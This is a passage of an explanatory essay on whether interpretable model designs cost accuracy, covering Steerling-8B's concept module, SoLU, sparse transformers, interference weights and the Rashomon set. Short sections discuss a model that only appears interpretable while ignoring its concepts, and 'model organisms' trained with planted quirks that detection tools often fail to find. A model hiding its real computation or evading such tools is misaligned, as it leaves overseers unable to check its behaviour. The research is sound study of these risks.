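This is good evidence that Atlas names its groups of passages sensibly. It does not show that Steerling's internal variables correspond to those names, because the participants saw words from labelled training text and nothing from inside the model.

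### Four losses and a defence against leakage

Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

task loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with Atlas's labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the program combines the activations kₜ at the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

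k(passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. One strong activation is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn where in the passage the concept belongs.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the labelled concepts leave out:

‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

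where k̂_true is the known part computed from Atlas's labels. This keeps the residual small. The independence loss is high when the known and unknown parts rise and fall together, which discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones. It detects only linear relationships. The program also switches the residual off at random during training, so that the model does not come to depend on it.

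A concept loss alone would not prevent concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. To limit leakage, they use teacher forcing, a weaker version of Koh and colleagues' independent training. At first, the program always replaces the model's concept estimates with Atlas's labels before computing the output. It gradually reduces this to half the time.

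This made a clear difference in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its embedding made most likely. The average rating was about 3.7 when the program kept using labels half the time, but only 2.6 when it stopped using them early in training. Accuracy was about the same in both cases.

However, the final stage of training removes this protection by reducing the use of labels to zero, since none are available when people use the model. The task loss can then push extra information into the concept activations. The match between names and tokens stayed good in the finished model, but this measure covers only the fixed embeddings. A "sports" concept could favour sports words even if its activation depended partly on gender.

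### The scaling study

To measure how the concept module affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the module, using the same data and training settings. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on more, so they tried four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. The budgets included the concept module's computation.

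They then fitted a curve to the lowest losses:

lowest loss = a · C^α

where C is compute and a and α are constants. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Family | Compute (operations) | α | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, ordinary | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 14.9% |
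| Diffusion, ordinary | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that adding concepts leaves a small, constant gap between the loss curves. They plot this gap but do not give its size, either in loss or in the extra compute needed to close it. Guide Labs' summary page, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), likewise says that models with and without concepts improve at the same rate. But the fitted rates differ, and taken literally, they imply that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

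The researchers do not believe this either. They used the same list of concepts for every model size, so the concept module makes up 89 percent of the parameters in their smallest model and about 4 percent in Steerling. This handicaps the smallest models and makes the curve look steeper than it should. It is an advantage of the method that the module takes up a smaller share of larger models, but this makes it hard to tell from these curves what the gap would be in a large model.

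The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The largest amount in the table is only about 50 times the smallest. The ranges for models with and without concepts overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 760 times as many as the largest models without concepts in the study. The results are therefore evidence against a performance penalty that grows quickly in small models, but they do not measure the penalty at Steerling's size.

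In an earlier company post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) also compared models with and without concepts, at three sizes and in both left-to-right and diffusion designs. Average accuracy on five tests was almost the same, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax". That version of the module had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. In the later report, removing the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, from about 36 to 31 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. The two projects used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement, but the later result weakens the case that a strict bottleneck barely reduces accuracy.

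### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability in the models with concepts. All four improved with compute in both families. The researchers used the smaller diffusion models to predict Steerling's results.

| Measure | Better when | Predicted for Steerling | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss on new text | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
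| Dependence between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output score from known and unknown concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept names and favoured tokens (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The concept loss is less impressive than it looks because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. In a test, Atlas's labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), provides better evidence by reporting an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts in new text. Ismail and colleagues had found that detection AUC stayed about the same as models grew.

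Steerling's independence loss, where lower is better, was below the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on compute alone, but above the 0.62 predicted by a formula that uses both model size and the amount of training text and fits the smaller models better. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run and again, to 2.86, after further training to follow instructions, so more training does not always separate the known concepts from the unknown ones.

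Mistral Small wrote the tags, named the concepts and judged whether the names matched the tokens. If it tends to favor its own wording, the last score may be too high. The human study gives some support for the names, but people did not repeat this test on Steerling.

### The 8-billion-parameter model

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 graphics processors for about three weeks. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, peaked halfway through training and then fell to 29.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to a training schedule that masked a growing share of the text, reaching about 80 percent of tokens. The schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in a small test. The model was also weak at mathematics and programming because its training data contained little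 of either.

Training on a further 150 billion tokens, a stage called mid-training, corrected much of this. The new data contained more mathematics and code, and the share of hidden tokens no longer rose. MMLU accuracy rose to 46.4 percent, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 percent.

The table compares the mid-trained model with others of similar size, using average accuracy on seven tests.

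| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% |

Steerling's score is about 6 percentage points, or 11 percent, below the other six models' average of 57.8 percent. This matches the researchers' statement that it is within roughly 10 percent of models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The gap varies widely between models. Steerling beats two older models but is 10 points behind LLaDA, which is also a masked diffusion model and was trained with only about twice the compute.

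None of these models is a matched control, because they differ from Steerling in their training data and often in their design. Most of their scores also come from their own developers, who may have used different test procedures. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but it doesn't show how much the module reduces accuracy. After training to follow instructions, Steerling was further behind, averaging 33.6 percent on six tests, compared with 45.4 percent for five similar models.

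Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling's loss with a forecast from the smaller models. They fitted the formula

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants to estimate. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72. This suggests that developers can plan such models in advance, although the result was somewhat worse than expected. But the smaller models also had concept modules, so the forecast says nothing about how well an ordinary model would have done.

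The next table summarises which comparisons isolate the effect of adding concepts.

| Comparison | What differed | Isolates the cost of concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling study, 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations | Concept module | Yes |
| Ismail and colleagues, three sizes | Earlier concept module | Yes, for that design |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the residual | Residual | No, both had concepts |
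| Steerling and its forecast | Size and amount of training | No, all had concepts |
| Steerling and other 7- to 8-billion-parameter models | Design, data, compute and test procedures | No |

### Steering the model with its concepts

If the model really uses its concepts, turning one up should change what it writes. To steer Steerling towards a concept c, the researchers add a multiple of its embedding to the hidden state in several of the transformer's layers:

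h ← h + γ · e_c

Here e_c is the embedding scaled to length 1, and γ sets the strength. The change happens before the concept module, so the rest of the transformer can respond to it.

They tested 72 random concepts and compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either is low.

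| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Description in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but made the text noticeably worse. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was no better than that of prompting the earlier, weaker model.

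Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their embeddings. The model uses separate weights to detect a concept and to express it, so adding the embedding for "sport" may not trigger the detector for "sport". Mid-training therefore included short phases in which the program added concepts to the hidden state. Two extra losses rewarded the model for detecting the added concept and for giving more probability to words typical of it. In a matched comparison, including these phases raised the combined steering score from 1.09 to 1.19, and accuracy on five other tests changed little.

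Subtracting a concept's embedding to suppress it can make unrelated words more likely, because every embedding raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. When the researchers subtracted a concept about publishing, the words "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They avoid this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, demonstrates adding, removing and combining concepts. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes correcting harmful answers by finding and suppressing the concepts behind them. One of its examples is a prompt that led Steerling to write instructions for an explosive device.

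### An independent test on medical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), who work outside the company, found in *Interpretability without actionability* that editing concepts did not help with a practical task. They gave Steerling 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 51 of the hazards.

The researchers then tried to correct Steerling's mistakes on the cases that doctors had written for the study. Steerling had missed 85 hazards in these cases and recognised 47. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set their activations to different values.

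| Change to Steerling | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both made the model worse overall. The best of the five settings tested for the hazard concepts was zero, the opposite of what one would expect if those concepts helped the model recognise hazards.

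Several features of the test may have put Steerling at a disadvantage. The version Guide Labs released in February 2026 had not been trained to follow instructions, but it had to answer a medical question in free text. Basu and colleagues also replaced the activations inside the concept module, so earlier layers could not respond as they do under the company's steering method. They also appear to have generated the answers with some randomness, so some answers might have changed without any intervention.

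They tested three post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model of similar size. The best method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had recognised. A simple classifier could separate hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly using Qwen's activations, yet none of the methods corrected most of Qwen's mistakes. Turning an explanation into a correction was therefore difficult in Qwen as well as Steerling, and building concepts into the model did not solve the problem here.

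### How much passes through the named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the output score in the mid-trained model. This figure is the share

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

averaged over many predictions. It counts known and unknown concepts together. In the "dose" example, the known concepts contribute 2.05, the unknown one 1.20 and the residual 0.75, which gives a share of 81 percent. If the known concepts contributed 0.05 and the unknown one 3.20, the share would be the same, although a reader would recognise almost nothing in the explanation. The figure of over 84 percent in Guide Labs' release post has the same limitation. Neither tells us how much of a prediction depends on concepts with names that Atlas supplied.

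Taking shares of a single score is also a problem because the model's choice depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a model is choosing between "50" and "500" as the number of milligrams in a dose. A known concept, "pharmacology", adds 5 points to both, and the residual adds 1 point to "50" and nothing to "500". Concepts account for 5 of the 6 points for "50", or 83 percent, but the choice depends entirely on the residual.

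Guide Labs tested the residual more directly by removing it from the finished model, which had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the 84 percent figure, because removing the residual would have caused a larger drop if many answers depended on it. The test doesn't show how much the model relies on known concepts and how much on unknown ones. A stricter test would also remove the unknown concepts and measure what the model can do with the known ones alone.

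### Could the model only look interpretable?

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concept loss might train the model only to look interpretable. The model could learn to activate the right concepts for each passage without using them to generate text.

The exact sum addresses part of this objection because each concept's contribution is a term in the score. A concept that contributes 1.8 points raises the score by 1.8. If the model detected concepts correctly but ignored them when choosing words, their contributions would be close to zero or the same for every token, and a user could see this. By contrast, a separate classifier trained to read concepts from an ordinary model may find information that plays no part in the output.

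However, the sum is exact whatever the concepts mean. The residual is defined as the hidden state minus the concept parts, so adding them back together always gives the original hidden state. A developer could replace the embeddings with random numbers, recalculate the residual, and still get an exact sum. The explanation's usefulness therefore depends on whether the named parts are large enough to matter and whether their names are accurate.

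Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing a variable. It is semantically faithful if the variable's description is accurate and the explained part covers enough of the prediction. The sum gives the exact effect of changing one concept's contribution at the final step, but it cannot rule out leakage, which they classify as a failure of semantic faithfulness. If a "sports" concept also encoded gender, its effect on the score could still be calculated exactly.

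Because the concept names are fixed before training, two versions of Steerling would have the same list of named concepts, and a user could compare their explanations directly. Their activations and unknown concepts would still differ. This is a practical advantage over post-hoc tools such as sparse autoencoders, which can find different features in the same model when trained from different random starting points.

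The module also explains only the last step of the computation. Suppose Steerling answers a medical question and the largest contributions come from "pharmacology" and "formal tone". These show what the hidden state contained when the model generated the answer. They don't show how the earlier layers compared the patient's symptoms or whether those layers relied on a misleading detail in the prompt. The input attributions can point to influential words in the prompt, but not to the steps that connect them to the answer. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". About 96 percent of the parameters belong to the rest of the model, mainly a 32-layer transformer, and researchers still have to study those layers after training to learn how they work.

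## How much accuracy the methods cost, and whether a cost is unavoidable

The six cases use different baselines and different units for cost. The table lists the main result of each. SoLU and Monet belong to the same case but have separate rows because their results differ.

| Method | Constraint | Baseline | Same for both | Cost | Measure of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree regularisation, moderate penalty | A small tree can imitate the decisions | Same network without the penalty | Size, data | AUC 0.003 to 0.028 higher on three tasks, 0.062 lower on one | Average path length |
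| ProtoPNet | Class scores come from similarity to training patches | Ordinary network | Backbone, data | Between 2.9 points more accurate and 3.5 points less | None, only examples |
| Concept bottleneck | Predictions pass through named concepts | Ordinary network | Design, images | Knees: error 0.006 to 0.023 lower. Birds: 2.4 to 6.8 points less accurate | Concept accuracy, effect of corrections |
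| SoLU with normalisation | Neurons in a layer compete | Transformer with GeLU | Size, almost the same compute | Performs like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size | Blinded rating of neurons |
| Monet, better version | Each layer consists of 262,144 small experts | Llama-style transformer | Training tokens, almost the same size | 0.6 to 1.0 points less accurate | Effect of removing experts |
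| Weight-sparse transformer | Up to 999 in 1,000 weights are zero | Dense transformer | Capability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Number of edges in a circuit |
| Steerling's concept module | Output scores are a sum of concepts and a residual | Small models without the module | Data, training settings | A small gap in loss of unstated size, not measured at 8 billion parameters | Four automatic measures |

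### Which costs can be compared

ProtoPNet and the concept bottlenecks can be compared because both classify the same 200 bird species, and the best ordinary networks in both studies were about 82 percent accurate. When each method used its best backbone, ProtoPNet was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the joint bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate.

The bottleneck had an advantage, though, because it learned from concept labels that the ordinary network never saw. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task, without having to base its answer on them. It misclassified 16.2 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network and 19.9 percent for the joint bottleneck. The bottleneck's error is therefore 3.7 points above this fairer baseline, rather than 2.4. On the knee X-rays, the side-task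 network had an error of 0.425, so the joint bottleneck's 0.418 is hardly an improvement. The ordinary network's error was 0.441, and most of the bottleneck's apparent gain over it probably came from the extra labels.

Size and compute give a rough way to compare the language models. A SoLU model performs like an ordinary model that is at most about 5 percent smaller. Monet's largest version performed like an ordinary model with about 30 percent fewer parameters, so it needs roughly 1.4 times as many parameters to match an ordinary model. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models. The groups used different training data and tests, but those differences can't explain a gap this wide.

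Steerling cannot be placed on this scale because its developers did not report the size of its gap in loss. The size matters because two gaps that could both look small on a graph can take very different amounts of compute to close. On the developers' scaling curve for ordinary diffusion models, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.053. A model whose loss is 1 percent too high therefore needs 1.01^(1/0.053), or about 1.2 times, the compute to catch up, and one whose loss is 5 percent too high needs about 2.5 times the compute.

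The entries in the last column of the table can't be compared with one another, because nobody knows how many edges in a circuit are equivalent to one question in a decision tree. A method may also lose little accuracy because it constrains the network only weakly. SoLU's accuracy loss became negligible only after its designers added a normalisation step that may let superposition back in, and Steerling has a residual that carries whatever its concepts miss. Barbiero and colleagues write that SoLU and weight sparsity constrain how a model computes but not what its parts mean, whereas a concept bottleneck constrains what the concepts mean but not how most of the network computes.

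### A constraint cannot lower the best training loss

The simplest argument for an unavoidable cost is mathematical. Let Θ be all possible settings of a network's weights, and let S be the settings that satisfy some interpretability constraint. Then

min L(θ) over S ≥ min L(θ) over Θ

because every setting in S is also in Θ. The same holds for a penalty. If θ* has the lowest task loss of all settings, then the setting that minimises task loss plus penalty cannot have a lower task loss than θ*.

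This is true, but it doesn't prove that the constraint must reduce accuracy. The two sides may be equal, since one of the best settings might satisfy the constraint. The inequality also concerns training examples, while users care about new ones. A network that memorises noisy examples has a lower training loss than one that learns the pattern behind them, but it does worse on new data. This is why a penalty on the regional trees could raise test accuracy in the task with five rectangular regions.

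This exception applies less to large language models. Developers usually train them on so much text that most passages appear only once or a few times. Almost every training example is therefore new to the model, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text. A constraint that raises the training loss will usually raise the loss on unseen text too.

A second gap in the argument is that training rarely finds the best setting. Training changes the weights in small steps, so the result depends on the steps taken, and a constraint can make good weights easier or harder to reach. Koh and colleagues built two versions of their joint bird model. One passed the label predictor a probability for each concept and misclassified 22.4 percent of the birds. The other passed the raw scores from which those probabilities are calculated and misclassified 19.9 percent. Both versions carry the same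 information, so missing information cannot explain the 2.5-point difference. Koh and colleagues suspect that converting the scores to probabilities made training harder, although the difference could also arise because a linear label predictor can use raw scores in slightly different ways than probabilities.

Some of the drawbacks of weight sparsity have a similar cause. Gao and colleagues report that their training procedure leaves many neurons that never activate, which wastes compute, and that it probably searches possible connection patterns inefficiently. Better training could reduce both problems without relaxing the sparsity constraint.

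The inequality compares only networks within one set Θ, which means networks of the same size, so a large constrained network can still be more accurate than a small unconstrained one. When Gao and colleagues widened their models and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, loss fell and circuits shrank. A developer can therefore often gain interpretability without losing accuracy by using a larger network.

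### What a network loses if neurons cannot share features

The superposition argument gives a specific reason to expect interpretable networks to be less accurate than ordinary networks of the same size. A small calculation shows how the drop in accuracy depends on how often features occur.

Suppose a network has one neuron and must report two features, x₁ and x₂. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the reported and true values. The network has two options:

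- **Drop a feature.** The neuron records x₁, and the network always reports x₂ as 0. The error is 1 whenever the second feature is present, so it averages p.
- **Share the neuron.** The activation is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reports ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is present, both reports are correct. If both are present, they cancel out and the network reports two zeros, an error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p².

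| Probability of each feature (p) | Error from dropping one | Error from sharing | Dropping ÷ sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 |

Sharing is better than dropping a feature only when each feature is present less than half the time. Its advantage is a factor of 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a feature is present, so it grows without limit as features become rarer. Letting the network make a constant guess when it has no information would hardly change the figures for rare features.

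Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and must represent 2,000 features, each of which appears in 1 percent of inputs. If it gives half the features their own neurons and drops the rest, its average error is 10 per input. If the features share neurons, the error is 0.2. Without sharing, the network would need 2,000 neurons to bring the error to zero. Most of the features that matter in language are probably rare, so banning shared neurons should substantially reduce accuracy at a fixed network size.

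SoLU provides some evidence for this. Without normalisation, it discouraged sharing and made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller. *Interpretability isn't free*, a forum post, infers from the SoLU results that interpretability has "an insoluble core". The results don't support so general a claim, because they concern one activation function in networks of fixed width. Gao and colleagues are less certain. Their sparse circuits still spread some concepts over several nodes, and they think a little superposition might always help. But they also suggest that models with millions of neurons per layer, instead of thousands, might not need it.

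Extra neurons need not add much computation. In the example with 2,000 features, only about 20 are present in any one input. A network that could skip its idle neurons would need more memory than one with shared neurons, but it might do little more computation. Mixture-of-experts models work on this principle, and Gao and colleagues hope to combine experts with sparse weights. The toy calculation therefore implies that a network without shared neurons must be wider, but how much more compute it needs depends on hardware and training methods.

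### Connections that only do harm

In the toy calculation, sharing causes errors that remain because not sharing would be worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic found such errors in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters.

The model stores its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and its other features in a residual stream of only 256 channels. Turner and colleagues calculated the direct effects that pass through these channels, which they call virtual weights. These include each token's effect on every feature and on every possible next token. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of real parameters, so training cannot set each one separately. Adjusting a real parameter to improve one useful virtual weight also changes many others.

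For example, the model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces and correctly predicts "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the predicted likelihood of the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weight" for a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful in this way.

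They scored virtual weights with two measures. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the amounts the weight adds to each possible token's score, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's probabilities p. If a weight adds c to the score of only one token, which has probability q, the variance is c² · q · (1 − q). A weight that adds 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0005, while one that adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.1. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target token was already very unlikely, as "utions" usually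 is.

Most virtual weights mattered very little. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and in each group of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training had evidently corrected the most harmful connections but left many of the less harmful ones uncorrected.

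This supports both sides of the argument over whether interpretability must reduce accuracy. The model has many connections that contribute nothing, so a version without them would be easier to read and no less accurate. But that version is not available at the same size, because the harmful connections come from compressing many features into 256 channels, and nobody can delete a single virtual weight by editing a real parameter. Turner and colleagues regard harmful weights as a sign of an inherent trade-off between fitting in more circuits and keeping them from interfering with each other.

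Even the expanded model was complicated. In a random sample, 48 percent of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Keeping 99 percent of the total benefit would take about 14 percent of the virtual weights, or 45 million connections, to describe a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping 90 percent would take about 8 million connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that better-chosen features would need fewer connections.

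The model was also small and trained on only about 98 million tokens. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

### The Rashomon set

The best-known case that interpretability need not reduce accuracy comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on ProtoPNet, in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

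Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose loss is close to the best achievable:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains the models whose loss is at most ε above that of the best model, f*, where ε is the extra loss that the developer will accept. It is named after the Japanese film Rashomon, in which witnesses give different but plausible accounts of the same crime. Rudin argued that if many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Wu and colleagues had based tree regularisation on a similar hope.

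A large Rashomon set does not have to contain an interpretable model, but it is guaranteed to if every model has an interpretable neighbour so similar that swapping the two raises the loss by no more than ε. The best model's neighbour then has a loss within ε of the best, so it is in the Rashomon set. The guarantee therefore depends on how much a small change in the predictions reduces accuracy.

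How much accuracy a simple rule loses depends on how predictable the outcome is. Suppose the rule disagrees with the best model on 10 percent of cases. If the best model is right on 55 percent of those cases and the rule on the other 45 percent, the rule loses 10 percent of 10 points, or one percentage point of accuracy. If the best model is right on 99 percent of them, the rule loses 9.8 points. Arrests, deaths and loan defaults depend on events that no dataset records, so many of these cases are close to coin tosses. The species of a bird in a clear photograph is usually certain, so disagreements with the best model lower accuracy much more.

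Rudin limited her claim about simple models mainly to tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Results on tables generally support her claim. For example, logistic regression did about as well as the penalised neural network on the seven datasets Hammer and colleagues used.

Images and text lack columns of this kind. Barbiero and colleagues point out that linear models and decision trees are used on the assumption that their inputs are meaningful, which isn't true of pixels. An interpretable image model first has to learn meaningful inputs, such as prototypes or concepts, and its results depend on how well these fit the task. Using concepts didn't lower accuracy on knee X-rays, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object.

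Nobody has found a fully interpretable language model with a loss close to the best. The uncertainty in predicting the next word ought to favour simple models, but the acceptable ε is tiny, since in the SoLU experiments a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponded to roughly 5 percent of a model's size. To come that close, a model must also capture a vast number of facts and patterns, far too many for a short list of rules. If the Rashomon set for language includes an interpretable model, it must be interpretable in the sense that a person can look up and understand any part, because the whole would be too large to grasp.

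The argument also implies only that such a model exists. If only one accurate model in a billion is interpretable, ordinary training will almost never find one. Developers would still need a penalty or constraint to steer training toward an interpretable model, and they would face the practical difficulties described in the six cases.

### Equal behaviour, unequal interpretability

The Rashomon argument assumes that models can behave alike and still differ in how easy they are to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in language models trained to have an odd or undesirable behaviour. Researchers use these models, called model organisms, to test whether interpretability tools detect the behaviour.

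The researchers gave two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, one of three harmless quirks. Some models believed false facts about baking cakes, some preferred Italian food, and some kept mentioning submarines when the subject was military. For each quirk, the researchers used seven training methods, including these:

- imitation of example conversations that show the quirk
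- further training on documents, such as news articles, that have the quirk built into them
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- integrated DPO, which hides the quirk among the preference data the original developers used

They adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points. They also trained 96 students, fresh models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

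One of the four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A separate language model, which had not been told the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The table shows this model's average success rate.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
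| Imitating another model, all students | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Models with similar behaviour therefore differed several-fold in how easy they were to interpret. Chance does not seem to explain this, because the scores barely changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models twice with the data in a different order. It is encouraging for the Rashomon argument that the training method makes a real difference to interpretability, but repeating the same training in the hope of a more readable model may not help. However, they tested retraining with only one quirk, which the tools seldom detected in any version.

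The study is weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. It matched the models on how often they showed one quirk but did not compare their general accuracy, so an easily interpreted model could have been worse at other things. It also measured only whether a tool can find one planted behaviour, which is much less than understanding how the model works.

The easiest models to interpret may have been easy because of a flaw in their training data. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that some of the data had an unnatural style, which left a mark that the tools could detect. Integrated DPO, the method closest to how a developer would really train a model, produced some of the hardest models to interpret. The best method also varied with the quirk, the base model and the tool, so the results do not give developers a general method for making models more interpretable.

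### Restoring accuracy with a residual

Barbiero and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by design. Their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, sets three conditions for a model that a person with limited time can understand. The model's concepts must have the same meaning in the model as they do for the person, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way the person can follow.

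They accept that these conditions can reduce accuracy. If Z is the input, C the concepts, Y the correct answer and Ŷ the model's prediction, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that the concepts give about the answer, and the other terms work the same way. Information can disappear at two points. The concepts may omit something relevant in the input, or the formula that combines them may be too simple to use everything they contain. As an example of the second problem, suppose a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the answer is its square. The concept determines the answer completely, but the best straight line through the three points is flat, so a linear model learns nothing from it.

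To recover the missing information, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual that must satisfy two conditions. The first is isolation, which means that the residual must not affect what the interpretable part learns. Suppose a model recognises apples from their roundness and size, with a residual that can see texture. If texture is the easier clue and both parts train together, the residual may do all the work while the interpretable part stops learning. Isolation prevents this by training the interpretable part F on its own loss and the residual r on

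L( stop[F(c)] + r(z), y )

where c stands for the concepts, z for the input and y for the correct answer. "Stop" means that training treats F's output as fixed, so this loss can change r but not F. Anyone who later removes the residual gets exactly the interpretable model that training without a residual would have produced. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks achieve the same thing by training the concept part first and then freezing it.

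The second condition, consistency, is that changing a concept must change the scores of the full model and the interpretable part by the same amount. If setting roundness to zero lowers the interpretable part's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's score by 0.5.

Barbiero and colleagues tested this with small language models based on GPT-2, trained on simple stories with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They compared five designs.

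| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Lowest | Not applicable |
| Bottleneck without residual | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Full effect |
| Bottleneck with unrestricted residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third |
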